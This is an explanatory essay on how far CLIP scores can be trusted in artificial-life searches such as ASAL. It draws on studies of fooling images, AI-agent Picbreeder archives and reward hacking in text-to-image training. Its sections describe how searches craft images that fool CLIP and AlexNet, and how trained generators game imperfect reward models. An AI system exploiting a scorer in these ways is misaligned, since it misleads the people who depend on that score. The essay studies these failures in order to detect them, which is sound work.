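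### CLIP's judgement of paintings

Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, compared scores from nine versions of CLIP with human ratings, though for paintings rather than simulations. Unless the text names another version or gives a range, their percentages and correlations for CLIP below are for ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 numbers, like those in ASAL's code. They don't name the version they used for the raw similarities or the test for defects.

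CLIP is good at telling what a painting is of. Researchers tested it on 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington, using a language model to shorten the gallery's description of each. CLIP ranked the right summary first for 68% of the works and among the first ten for 97%. They also tested it on AI-Pastiche, a collection of 953 paintings that 12 image generators made from 73 prompts, and CLIP picked out the right prompt 88% of the time.

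These experiments also help interpret ASAL prompt scores. The average similarity between a generated painting and a summary of its own prompt was only 0.278, so a similarity of about 0.3 is normal for a picture that fits its text, even though the scale goes up to 1.

CLIP did much worse on style. It ranked the right style first for only 32% of the gallery's works, and the best version, ViT-L/14@336px, reached 46%. CLIP misclassified one Post-Impressionist painting as "Academic" because of a difference of only 0.004 in similarity (0.171 for "Academic" and 0.167 for its own style). Asperti and colleagues think that CLIP's embeddings depend more on objects and scenes than on brushwork, colour and composition, because captions usually describe what a picture shows. If so, Lenia is a hard case for CLIP, since its patterns have colour, texture and composition but no familiar objects.

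In the experiment most relevant to ASAL, people looked at pictures that different generators had made from the same prompt and rated how well each one fitted it as good, neutral or bad. Asperti and colleagues then compared the average ratings with CLIP's similarities. The correlation was 0.41, and between 0.38 and 0.44 for all nine versions. The average correlation between two people's ratings was about 0.7.

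The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for, which is 17% for CLIP and 49% for a second person. This comparison still favors CLIP, because a group's average rating is less noisy than one person's and so should be easier to predict. If individual raters correlate at 0.7 and their errors are independent, a typical rater should correlate with the average of a large group at about 0.84.

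CLIP can find the right prompt 88% of the time and still agree only weakly with people, because the two tasks are very different. Finding the prompt requires telling a battle scene from a riverside, while agreeing with people requires ranking a dozen or so pictures of the same scene. ASAL's search for a prompt needs the second ability, since the optimiser ranks 16 candidates for one prompt in every round. If the prompt is a caterpillar, CLIP's ranking may be quite reliable early in the search, when most candidates look nothing like one, but it is probably a much poorer guide to which candidate people would pick once all 16 look something like a caterpillar.

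### Defects and missing figures

Asperti and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's embeddings contain information about visible defects, such as extra fingers and distorted faces. People had rated the defects in each picture, and the researchers tried to predict these ratings with linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. The R² was close to 0, so the predictions were about as accurate as giving every picture the average rating.

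This matters for prompts because CLIP scales each picture's embedding to length 1, and the cosine similarity with any fixed prompt is then a weighted sum of the numbers in that embedding. If no weighted sum tracks the defects, no prompt's score can either, and adding "without defects" to the text wouldn't help. However, the regression had to estimate at least 512 weights from only 953 pictures, so it may have missed a relationship that more data would reveal.

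A second result doesn't depend on that regression. Combining CLIP's similarity with the human defect ratings raised the correlation with people's ratings of fit from 0.41 to 0.48. The survey instructed people to consider defects, so the defect ratings were bound to be relevant, but the improvement means CLIP's score was missing at least some of that information.

CLIP gave high scores to some pictures that people marked down for missing part of the prompt. One prompt described a fight between two knights on horseback, but the picture contained only one knight. In another picture, one of two figures was missing. These are only two examples, but they are worrying for ASAL's sequence "one cell" then "two cells", because the prompts differ only in the number of objects. CLIP may do better with two discs on a plain background than with a crowded battle scene. Scoring a few hundred drawings of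 one, two and three discs against both prompts would be enough to find out.

### Ranking abstract drawings

Krol and McCormack (2026), in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, worked with abstract line drawings, which are more like ASAL's images than paintings of knights are. An artist had written the program that makes the drawings, basing it on the harmonograph, a 19th-century drawing machine with swinging pendulums. Seventeen parameters control each drawing. The artist made 1,500 pairwise comparisons among 100 designs, and a rating system originally designed for competitive games turned the results into a ranking.

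One of the automatic judges was CLIP-IQA, a method that uses CLIP with a pair of opposite prompts. If s₁ is the picture's similarity to "Good Design" and s₂ its similarity to "Bad Design", the score is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

so only the difference between the two similarities matters. This is a neat way round the lack of a threshold in CLIP, because the second prompt provides something to compare the first with. CLIP normally multiplies its similarities by about 100 before this step, and CLIP-IQA presumably does too. Similarities of 0.258 and 0.240 would then give a score of 0.86. Without the multiplication they would give 0.50, and it would be almost impossible to get scores like the 0.86 and 0.84 that Krol and McCormack show for two of the designs.

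The other judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that takes in pictures and text and produces text. It received two drawings at a time, described both, and picked the better one. The table compares the rankings from these two judges, and from the best of four older complexity measures, with the artist's ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The overlaps are approximate counts of designs, calculated from the published overlap scores.

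| Judge | Rank correlation | Shared designs in top 10 | Shared designs in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.79 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, in pairs | 0.80 | 1 | 9 |
| Best complexity measure | 0.43 | 0 | 2 |

Both models did no better than chance at finding the artist's ten favourites among the 100 designs, even though a correlation of 0.79 is high, and far higher than any in the study of paintings. Two random lists of ten would share one design on average. Neither model shared any designs with the artist's top five.

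Both results can be true because the 100 designs included many bad ones. A judge who could tell the better 50 designs from the worse 50, but ordered each half at random, would have a rank correlation of about 0.75. The models may be doing little more than this, although the nine shared designs in the top 20, compared with four expected by chance, suggest that they can make somewhat finer distinctions.

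The test covers only one artist, and the researchers picked the words "Good Design" and "Bad Design" by trial and error because they gave the best-looking results. Still, CLIP seems good enough to filter out obvious messes for ASAL, which would save a researcher a lot of time. The evidence that it can find the best patterns among the decent ones is much weaker.

Krol and McCormack also had the artist evolve new designs with each judge. Under CLIP-IQA, the prompts "insect-like form" and "not insect-like form" produced nothing like an insect, although the program can draw rough approximations of one. The artist felt more in control with Qwen3-VL-8B, which led to some butterfly-like designs. But designs evolved with Qwen3-VL-8B also tended to become too dark and dense, and instructions to avoid this didn't fully solve the problem.

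Qwen3-VL-8B, the better control, took about 16 minutes to compare all 4,950 pairs of the 100 designs, while CLIP-IQA scored the designs in less than a second. ASAL's search for one prompt scores 160,000 pictures, so the difference in time would be considerable.

### Picbreeder without people

Picbreeder was a website, open from 2008 until about 2016, where people bred pictures. Visitors picked the pictures they liked and got a new set of mutated offspring. They could publish the result for others to continue breeding. Nobody set a target, yet people bred pictures of faces, cars, insects and a well-known skull. Kenneth Stanley co-created the site, and it became a standard example of open-ended discovery by people.

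Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the visitors. Akarsh Kumar, ASAL's first author, was part of the team. In ASAL, CLIP supplies distances and a separate algorithm decides which simulations to keep, whereas in the new Picbreeder the model itself chooses among the pictures and writes down its reasons. The experiment therefore tests the broader hope that a model can replace people in this kind of search, but it doesn't test CLIP directly.

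Each picture comes from a small neural network. The network takes in the position of a pixel and its distance from the centre, and puts out a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Running it for every pixel paints the whole picture, and small changes to the network usually change the picture in a coherent way. A session goes as follows:

1. The agent, which in most experiments is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a sample of 100 pictures from the shared archive. A fifth each are top-rated, best new, most branched, latest and random.
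2. It picks one picture to continue from, or starts afresh with random networks.
3. It receives 15 candidates, picks one or more as parents, and receives their offspring. It can also switch colour on or off and change the strength of the mutations.
4. After 20 generations, it publishes one picture with a title.

Ten agents work on the archive simultaneously. After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model rates a sample of the archive from 1 to 5. Each experiment has 2,000 sessions that produce one picture each, and the researchers repeated each experiment six times. They fixed the length of the sessions because agents with more freedom tended to publish almost immediately and leave. Human sessions averaged 22 generations, although half lasted 11 or fewer.

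*The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), Sakana AI's announcement of the work, describes a process with "no target image and no explicit definition of what counts as progress". There was no target image, but Earle and colleagues did give each agent a loose goal. The instructions in their appendix include "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", a goal the original website didn't set for its visitors.

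### The agents' archives against the human archive

For comparison, Earle and colleagues used 9,758 pictures that people had published on the original site, together with their ancestry. They measured each archive in four ways:

- Semantic recall covers 1,824 names of everyday things. For each name, the program finds the best-matching picture in the archive, and then it averages over all the names. The paper's text calls the quantity a distance, but higher values are better, so it must be a similarity.
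- Visual coverage is the spread of the pictures in an embedding space. The program picks 100 pictures that lie far apart and finds how large a sphere around each one has to be for the spheres to take in the whole archive.
- Semantic coverage is the same measure for one-sentence captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes for the pictures.
- Tree balance is higher when the family tree branches evenly, and lower when most pictures descend from a few favourites.

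To see how coverage works, suppose each embedding is a single number, the archive has pictures at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the program picks two representatives instead of 100. If it starts with the picture at 0, it next picks the farthest one, at 10. The picture at 2 is then the farthest from its nearest representative, so the radius is 2. If the pictures at 1 and 2 were copies of the one at 0, the radius would be 0.

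In the table below, the default agent makes all its own choices, sees the current turn and the one before, and has no special personality. Each of the other agent rows changes one of these settings.

| Archive | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default agent | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 5% random actions | 0.086 | 0.619 | 0.702 | 0.246 |
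| 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 50% random actions | 0.085 | 0.633 | 0.709 | 0.260 |
| 75% random actions | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| 100% random actions during breeding | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No earlier turns | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| 2 earlier turns | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.339 |
| 10 earlier turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
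| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Human | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

The default agent's pictures are barely more varied than those from random choices, with visual coverage of 0.614 against 0.612. The agent does better at producing recognisable things. Recall was slightly higher than with no model even when the model only chose where to start and rated the results, and every choice during breeding was random.

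The main problem was that agents kept returning to the same forms, filling the archives with foxes and fishbones. When they could see ten earlier turns, they published huge numbers of soda-can tops. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), an interactive page by the same researchers, includes a leaderboard from one of these runs in which every top picture is a can top with an average rating of 5.00. People would surely have tired of them, but the same model bred and rated the can tops, so the ratings did nothing to correct its bias toward them.

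More memory didn't reliably help. Agents that could see the whole session produced more varied pictures than agents that could see ten earlier turns, but their instructions also included an extra request for novelty, so the added memory may not be the cause. A newer model didn't help either, as Gemini 3 Pro scored lower on recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro and was especially likely to produce pictures of mushrooms.

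People also moved through the space of pictures differently from the agents. In one human lineage, a face led to an eye, then a frog, then a car. The agents' route to a car went from a chrome bird to a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. These two lineages were hand-picked, but they fit the general pattern Earle and colleagues describe, in which people take bigger steps and end up with sharper pictures.

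### More personalities and more noise

The most effective change was giving the agents different personalities. A language model wrote 1,000 short descriptions, such as "You are searching for a visual representation of 'jealousy'", and each session used one at random. With only ten personalities, visual coverage fell slightly, apparently because each agent stayed in its own part of the archive. One agent looking for the red of terracotta clay published many nearly identical red squares.

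With 1,000 personalities, an agent seldom finds its own kind of picture in the sample of 100, so it has to start from another kind. The visual coverage of these archives was close to that of the human archive, at 0.665 against 0.681. Their semantic coverage was about the same, since the difference between 0.734 and 0.730 is well within the standard error of 0.013.

However, Earle and colleagues report that 10–20% of the pictures in the many-agent archives (200 to 400 in an archive of 2,000) were dense, noisy patterns, usually grey, that people can't interpret. Such patterns were almost absent from the other experiments. The researchers compare them to adversarial attacks, inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, and the interactive page compares them to fooling images.

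Earle and colleagues suspect that many agents shaped these patterns in turn, until a single picture could pass for several things. The same grey texture could satisfy an agent whose goal is jealousy and another whose goal is campfire smoke. If so, captioning one of these pictures several times should give very different captions. They propose this test but haven't reported doing it.

The noisy patterns may have inflated the best scores in the table. Semantic coverage depends on captions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that chose the pictures. If it describes one grey texture as smoke and the next as feathers, the captions lie far apart and the archive appears more varied, even though a person would see two grey textures. Recalculating the coverage without the noisy patterns would show how much of the improvement comes from them.

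No outside judges compared the archives. Earle and colleagues give their own impression that the human pictures are "more evocative and diverse", and suggest careful studies with people as a next step. They knew where each archive came from, so they may have slightly favored the human one. But if they are right, the measures in the table don't capture much of the difference they saw. This is also a problem for ASAL's illumination, which relies on the same kind of distance. Its algorithm would remove the soda cans but could keep the noisy patterns.

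## How a simulation can earn a high score without the intended property

When a search for "a self-replicating pattern" ends with a high score, the winning simulation may really replicate, it may only look as if it does, or it may look like nothing of the kind. The prompts in these examples are real, but the simulations are invented:

- The property is present. In Lenia, a blob grows, narrows in the middle and separates into two blobs, and each of them later does the same. "A self-replicating pattern" is an accurate description.
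- The simulation is a lookalike. In Particle Life, two round clusters condense separately out of the random starting positions and come to rest side by side. The last picture would pass for "cell division", but no cell has divided.
- The picture is a fooling image. Lenia fills the grid with green and yellow ripples, and CLIP gives them a higher similarity to "a caterpillar" than it gives most photographs of caterpillars. People see only ripples.

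Whether a high-scoring rollout is a success or a lookalike depends on the prompt. A picture that looks like a Fibonacci spiral has the intended property, because a spiral is only a shape. "Cell division", one of Sakana AI's prompts for Particle Life, is a process, so a picture can resemble it without the process occurring. For "a caterpillar", an artist may want only the shape, while a researcher may want a body that crawls and holds together, so the same rollout could be a success for the artist and a lookalike for the researcher.

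A simulation can also have the property without looking like it, but a search that scores pictures has no reason to find it.

### Why strong optimisation selects errors

Any imperfect score is partly a measure of the right thing and partly error. For one simulation, write

$$S = Q + E$$

where S is the score, Q is how well the picture really matches the prompt, and E is CLIP's error. A search keeps the simulation with the highest S. That simulation probably has a high Q, but it probably also has a high E, because both raise the score.

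Suppose that Q and E vary independently among random simulations, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 simulations then scores about 2.5 on average, half from Q and half from E. The best of 160,000, the number in one of ASAL's prompt searches, scores about 6.4, again half from each. E inflates the score more in the larger search, but the match is also much better, with an average Q of about 3.2 instead of 1.25.

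Rare, large errors change this. Suppose one simulation in 10,000 gets an extra error of 10 because it produces a texture that CLIP badly misjudges. A search of 16 simulations has a 0.16% chance of including one, but a search of 160,000 includes about 16 such simulations. One of them will almost certainly win, with a score of about 12.5 and a Q of about 1.25. The winner's real match is then no better than in a search of 16, although its score is five times as high.

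ASAL's optimiser moves towards high scores rather than sampling at random, so it can climb towards a large error once it has found the edge of one, but it can also miss an error that is surrounded by low scores. Experiments are needed to show how common such errors are in Lenia or Particle Life. Baid and colleagues improved a caterpillar by doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 rounds, which suggests that real improvement can continue for at least that long, although this is a single prompt and their own judgement. Kumar and colleagues, who ran 10,000 rounds, could save the best picture every thousand rounds and ask people to rank the pictures without knowing the order. If the ranking stopped improving at round 5,000 while the score kept rising, the later gains in score would mostly be errors.

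### Pictures that fool classifiers

Researchers knew about fooling images before CLIP existed. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for pictures that image classifiers label with high confidence. They had hoped the pictures would be recognisable. Their main target was AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories.

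The experiments used two ways of representing a picture. The direct encoding let evolution change each pixel separately. In the indirect encoding, evolution changed a small neural network that generated the picture. Picbreeder uses the same kind of network, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the direct encoding's pictures was 21.59% across the categories. But for 45 categories, the encoding produced pictures that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence, and these looked much like television static. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs, though most of its pictures were also unrecognisable. On a smaller network for reading handwritten digits, both encodings reached a median of 99.99% within 200 generations.

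The indirectly encoded pictures had some features of their target classes. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. A classifier only needs features that distinguish one category from the others, so evolution could produce those features without the rest of the object. The pictures often repeated these features many times, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, the classifier's confidence usually fell a little.

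Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because a classifier divides up the whole space of possible pictures, including vast regions that contain no photographs. A picture can lie deep inside the "starfish" region and still be far from every photograph of a starfish. CLIP has no fixed categories, but it also gives every picture an embedding, even one unlike anything in its training data.

Adding 9,000 fooling images to AlexNet's training data as a separate category reduced the network's median confidence in newly evolved pictures from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in that category, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing method. For handwritten digits, 15 rounds of evolving images and retraining made no difference.

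### One picture for many prompts

CLIP has the same weakness. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for single pictures that CLIP matches to many different texts. In one experiment, the texts were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the "Mona Lisa" and "Guernica". The search maximised the lowest of the ten similarities, so a picture had to match all ten texts to score well.

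The researchers made the pictures in three ways. The most direct started from noise and adjusted the pixels freely by gradient descent. The second started from an existing picture and changed each colour value by at most 15 on a scale from 0 to 255. The third used only CLIP's scores and searched with CMA-ES, the full version of ASAL's optimiser, for a compressed code that part of the image generator Stable Diffusion turned into a picture. The table gives the lowest and highest similarities across the ten titles.

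| Picture | Similarity to the titles |
|---|---|
| Each painting, with its own title | 0.27–0.33 |
| Random noise | 0.12–0.18 |
| Fooling image, free pixels | 0.54–0.55 |
| Fooling image, altered picture | 0.45–0.49 |
| Fooling image, CMA-ES | 0.32–0.38 |

When scores are rounded to two decimal places, all three fooling images match every title at least as well as the real painting with that title does. The "Mona Lisa" scores 0.32 for its own title, while the image with free pixels scores 0.55.

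In a second experiment, on 25 of AlexNet's categories, the CMA-ES image scored higher than 97.92% of real photographs of the same categories. It also scored higher than 74% of the photographs in the other 975 categories, which it hadn't targeted. This search is uncomfortably similar to ASAL's. It varied 3,136 numbers, close to the 3,117 in ASAL's Lenia, but it tried about 1.4 million pictures, compared with ASAL's 160,000, and had the harder task of matching 25 texts at once.

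Freiberger and colleagues trace the problem to the "modality gap". CLIP places texts and pictures in separate regions of its embedding space, so even a well-matched photograph has a similarity of only about 0.3 to its caption. Pictures unlike any photograph could therefore score much higher than 0.3. Moving a picture's embedding towards the text region should also raise its similarity to many prompts.

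Two checks could help detect fooling images in ASAL. A Lenia picture with a similarity of 0.5 to "a caterpillar" would be suspicious, although a normal score doesn't rule out a fooling image. It would also be suspicious if the picture scored high for unrelated prompts, such as "a pepperoni pizza".

The researchers also tried to fix the problem by shifting the two regions towards each other. The old fooling images then outscored at most 3.2% of the real photographs, but new ones made against the altered model still outscored between 39% and 63%. A separate network learned to detect fooling images with 99% accuracy, but Lenia would need a newly trained detector, since all its pictures look artificial.

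Two newer models that compare pictures with texts, BLIP (2022) and SigLIP (2023), also gave fooling images clearly higher scores than real photographs. A version of CLIP with a different kind of image encoder was somewhat more resistant, giving the two about the same scores. None of these models is recent, but the noisy, possibly adversarial pictures in the archives of Earle and colleagues suggest that much newer models still have related weaknesses.

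### Image generators trained to raise a score

Fooling images are extreme cases, in which researchers set out to exploit a model. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the aim is to make better pictures. They trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They use "reward hacking" to mean raising an imperfect score while doing worse at the real goal.

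They trained separate copies of the generator with different scores:

- HPS, a version of CLIP adjusted to predict which pictures people prefer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things in the prompt are in the picture
- ORM, a language model with vision that judges whether the picture fits the prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each copy improved mostly on the score it was trained on and closely related ones. Training with HPS produced brighter, oversaturated pictures that scored lower for containing the right objects. Training with the detector or ORM produced simple scenes built around one object, which scored lower for visual appeal. Every copy also made structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

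A test with 202 pairs of pictures helps explain why. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but only one contained an obvious error. HPS scored the correct picture higher in 108 pairs and the flawed one higher in 94, little better than chance. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Training on a score doesn't discourage errors that the score fails to reflect.

Hong and colleagues then added a score for artifacts. They used about 200 example pictures to refine the wording of a question that asks an existing vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic errors. The score is the probability that the model answers "no". The score was higher for the correct picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. The table shows the effect on realism, which GPT-4o rated from 0 to 1, for a small and a large version of Janus-Pro. T2I-R1 is an earlier training method that combines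 four scores.

| Training score | Small: alone | Small: with artifact score | Large: alone | Large: with artifact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

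The artifact score improved realism in every row. It also reduced visual appeal, which fell from 0.612 to 0.547 for the small version trained with HPS, apparently because the colours became less exaggerated.

But optimising an imperfect score didn't always make pictures worse. In the small version, every score improved realism, even without the artifact score. Only the large version got worse than its starting point, and only with HPS or Grounding DINO alone. One possible reason is that a stronger generator has fewer real improvements left to make than a weak one. GPT-4o is also a model, so people still need to confirm these gains.

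The artifact score would be hard to apply to ASAL. A vision-language model can recognise an extra arm because people have two, but a Lenia creature has no correct number of limbs. The more general lesson still applies to ASAL, because CLIP's score does not penalise a simulation that produces the right final image without the intended property.

### How far a constrained substrate protects ASAL

ASAL should produce few fooling images, mainly because a simulation can't set its pixels freely. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, while a Particle Life search controls only 42 numbers. No choice of attractions and repulsions could make the tiny, coordinated pixel changes that turn an ordinary picture into a match for ten paintings. Lenia has more parameters, but most of them set the starting state, which then goes through 256 steps of smoothing and growth to produce the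 final picture.

The experiments on CLIP fit this argument. Searching Stable Diffusion's compressed codes, which restricts the possible pictures, gave similarities of about 0.33, compared with 0.54 when pixels could vary freely. Limiting changes to 10 per colour value also gave poor results. However, the search through compressed codes had no gradients to follow, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

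With AlexNet, however, the indirect encoding fooled the network far more often than free pixels did, and in a quarter as many generations, even though it was more restricted. Restricting a search can make it easier by excluding the static that makes up most possible pictures and leaving smooth, repeated shapes, which are more likely to contain features that a model responds to. Lenia and Particle Life also produce smooth, repeated shapes, so any fooling images from them would probably look more like a field of spots in the right colours than like static.

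Some substrates also make particular targets easy to imitate. Baid and colleagues point out that Lenia favours circular patterns. They attribute this to its growth function, but the ring-shaped kernel seems a likelier cause, since the growth function treats every grid cell separately. These patterns can easily look like a cell, a microbe or a flower, so finding a disc with a dark centre doesn't show that the search has discovered cell-like behaviour.

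Neural cellular automata have much less protection against fooling images and seem the most likely of ASAL's substrates to produce them. Kumar and colleagues trained them by gradient descent through CLIP, which resembles the most effective way of making fooling images. The automata still have to produce the picture through local interactions, so they are more constrained than a set of independent pixels.

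Colour is a simpler shortcut in every substrate that has it. HPS rewarded Janus-Pro for bright colours, and the AlexNet "starfish" relied partly on orange and blue. The green and yellow particles in the Particle Life caterpillar may have raised its score in the same way. A search that also adjusts the rendering can exploit more of these shortcuts.

Restrictions on a simulation offer even less protection against lookalikes, and can make them the only possible result. For example, Particle Life has a fixed number of particles, so its cells can't keep growing and dividing without taking in particles from elsewhere. A search for cells that grow and divide this way can find only lookalikes.

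Kumar and colleagues published many of their winning pictures. If readers can recognise the target in a picture, that is good evidence that it isn't a fooling image, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because readers have already read the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues found that once people knew which label a network had chosen, they could often see why, even in pictures they wouldn't have recognised otherwise. A picture that everyone recognises can also come from a simulation that looks like the target but lacks the intended property.

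### Tests that separate the three cases

Several tests that need fairly little computation would show which case a form belongs to. The last column covers the forms that Kumar et al. and Baid et al. found with prompts.

| Test | What it can reveal | Reported for these forms? |
|---|---|---|
| Score the picture with a different model | A fooling image that exploits CLIP in particular | No |
| Have people match pictures to prompts without captions | Any fooling image | No |
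| Change the colours | A score that depends on colour more than form | No |
| Use new starting states | A result that depends on one arrangement | Only for "one cell" then "two cells" |
| Run the simulation for longer | A form that appears only near the scored moment | No |

Scoring with a different model needs no participants, but it can miss fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images for AlexNet and tested them on GoogLeNet, which has a different design, 17.3% still got the same label, as did 20.7% of those evolved for GoogLeNet and tested on AlexNet. A low score from a second model would be a good reason to distrust an ASAL picture, but a high score would be only moderately reassuring. Adding the second model to the search would weaken the test further. Evolving images to raise the average confidence of three networks still produced fooling images for 231 of the 1,000 categories,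 with at least 90% confidence.

The second model also has to accept text, which rules out DINOv2. SigLIP would work, or a vision-language model could describe the picture without access to the prompt.

People are better than CLIP at identifying fooling images, because by definition people don't see the target in them. Researchers could show participants 20 Lenia pictures with a shuffled list of their 20 prompts, and ask them to pick a prompt for each picture. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. CLIP would probably do very well on the same task, since the search chose each picture for its similarity to its prompt. If CLIP matched 19 pictures correctly and people matched only 8, many of the 12 that people missed would be fooling images or have prompts too vague for anyone to match. Including a few random simulations that the search hadn't selected would show how readily people see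 caterpillars in ordinary Lenia blobs.

Blurring is another quick check for fooling images. When Freiberger and colleagues blurred one small square of a fooling image at a time, its similarity to the targeted titles fell by 0.1 to 0.2, wherever the square was. Real paintings were less sensitive, and the effect depended on which part the researchers blurred. If blurring an empty corner of a Lenia picture greatly lowered its score for "a caterpillar", the score would have little to do with whether the pattern looked like one. The check wouldn't catch every fooling image, because the one made with CMA-ES was less sensitive than the others.

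Turning a green caterpillar purple might lower its score even if the shape is perfect, because purple caterpillars are rare. Comparing the winner with other simulations from the same search, all in the new colours, avoids this problem. Its form probably matters if it still ranks near the top, but if it drops to the middle, its high score came mostly from colour.

New starting states and longer runs are more useful for detecting lookalikes. In Particle Life, a new starting state requires only a new random seed. In Lenia, the starting state is part of the solution, so researchers could instead change a few of its values slightly or remove a small piece. This would test robustness, but a fragile form can still have the property.

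The simplest of these tests is to run the simulation for longer. A 256-step Lenia rollout could continue for 2,560 steps while people or a program count the separate blobs. A pattern that only looks like it is replicating may stop at two blobs, merge back into one or dissolve. A claim that a form maintains itself would need other tests, such as damaging it to see whether it recovers.

In Particle Life, every particle keeps its identity throughout the run, so a researcher can test for a split even more directly by tracing the particles in the two final clusters backwards. A split happened if both clusters came from one earlier cluster that broke apart. If their particles were never together, the final picture only looks like the result of a split, even if it scores high.

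## What makes a simulated form lifelike

"Lifelike" can mean that a form resembles a living thing or that it is organised like one. A wax apple has only the resemblance, while dried yeast is alive but looks like crumbs. Splitting in two wouldn't alone make a Particle Life cluster much like a living cell, because a drop of oil in a shaken jar also splits.

Biologists can usually use chemistry to decide what is alive. Artificial life researchers can't, because Langton's "life as it could be" includes forms with no chemistry at all, and Kumar and colleagues hope that searches like ASAL may one day find worlds where life evolves without DNA. The criteria therefore have to describe what a form does. Five are especially common:

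- Persistence: the form is a bounded individual that keeps itself going.
- Repair: it recovers its form after damage.
- Movement: it moves through its own internal processes, without a push from outside.
- Reproduction with inheritance: it makes new individuals, which share features that set their parent apart from others of its kind.
- Evolution: inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves, so the population changes over generations.

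Persistence and repair are central to the theory of autopoiesis, which dates from the 1970s. Movement matters in research on agency, such as *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2025). The account of evolution follows the biologist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 reduced natural selection to variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Lenia itself was developed to capture similar features, including self-regulation, motility, self-replication and evolvability, according to *Spatial interactions modulate tumor growth and immune infiltration*, which uses Lenia to model cancer.

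No single criterion defines life satisfactorily. A mule is alive but almost never reproduces. A flame moves, grows and starts new flames, but a candle lit from a blue gas burner burns yellow, so the new flame hasn't inherited the old one's colour.

### Autopoiesis and the Game of Life glider

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined "autopoiesis" to describe systems that keep producing their own parts. In a living cell, enzymes help make the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so they can keep working. Their definition has two conditions. The closure condition requires a network of processes to produce the components that keep that network running. The boundary condition requires the system to produce the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) notes that living systems meet the closure condition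 even though they exchange energy and matter with their surroundings.

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer applied both conditions to three Game of Life patterns: the block, a motionless square of four live cells; the blinker, a row of three that flips between horizontal and vertical; and the glider. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), he found that all three are autopoietic.

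The glider is the most persuasive of these. It has five live cells, and at every step two of them die and two dead cells come alive. After four steps it has the same shape again, one cell further along the diagonal, and each of the original five cells has died at least once. The shape outlasts its parts, much as a person's body outlasts most of its molecules. Each birth also depends on the glider's live cells.

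The block makes the result harder to accept because its four cells never visibly change. Each has three live neighbours, so they all survive forever. The block can count as self-producing because the rule recomputes every cell at each step, so a cell's survival depends on its neighbours. If a block is autopoietic, autopoiesis is a much weaker property than what most people mean by "lifelike".

*Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* quotes Maturana and Varela's claim that "autopoiesis in the physical space" is necessary and sufficient for life. A glider exists only in the space of its grid, so they wouldn't have had to call it alive even if it were autopoietic. The same work objects that autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a system can't be half closed. The criterion therefore can't rank a glider above a block, or a bacterium above a glider.

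According to *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), Beer acknowledged that under his method a pattern loses its identity if something interrupts its closure, even if the closure later recovers. A Lenia creature that lost a piece and grew it back could count as a new individual, which seems the wrong way to describe healing. Beer suggested that either the potential for closure or any organisational closure that persists could be enough for identity. Both alternatives would allow for repair, but a researcher would still have to choose between them.

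### Persistence and repair in ASAL's forms

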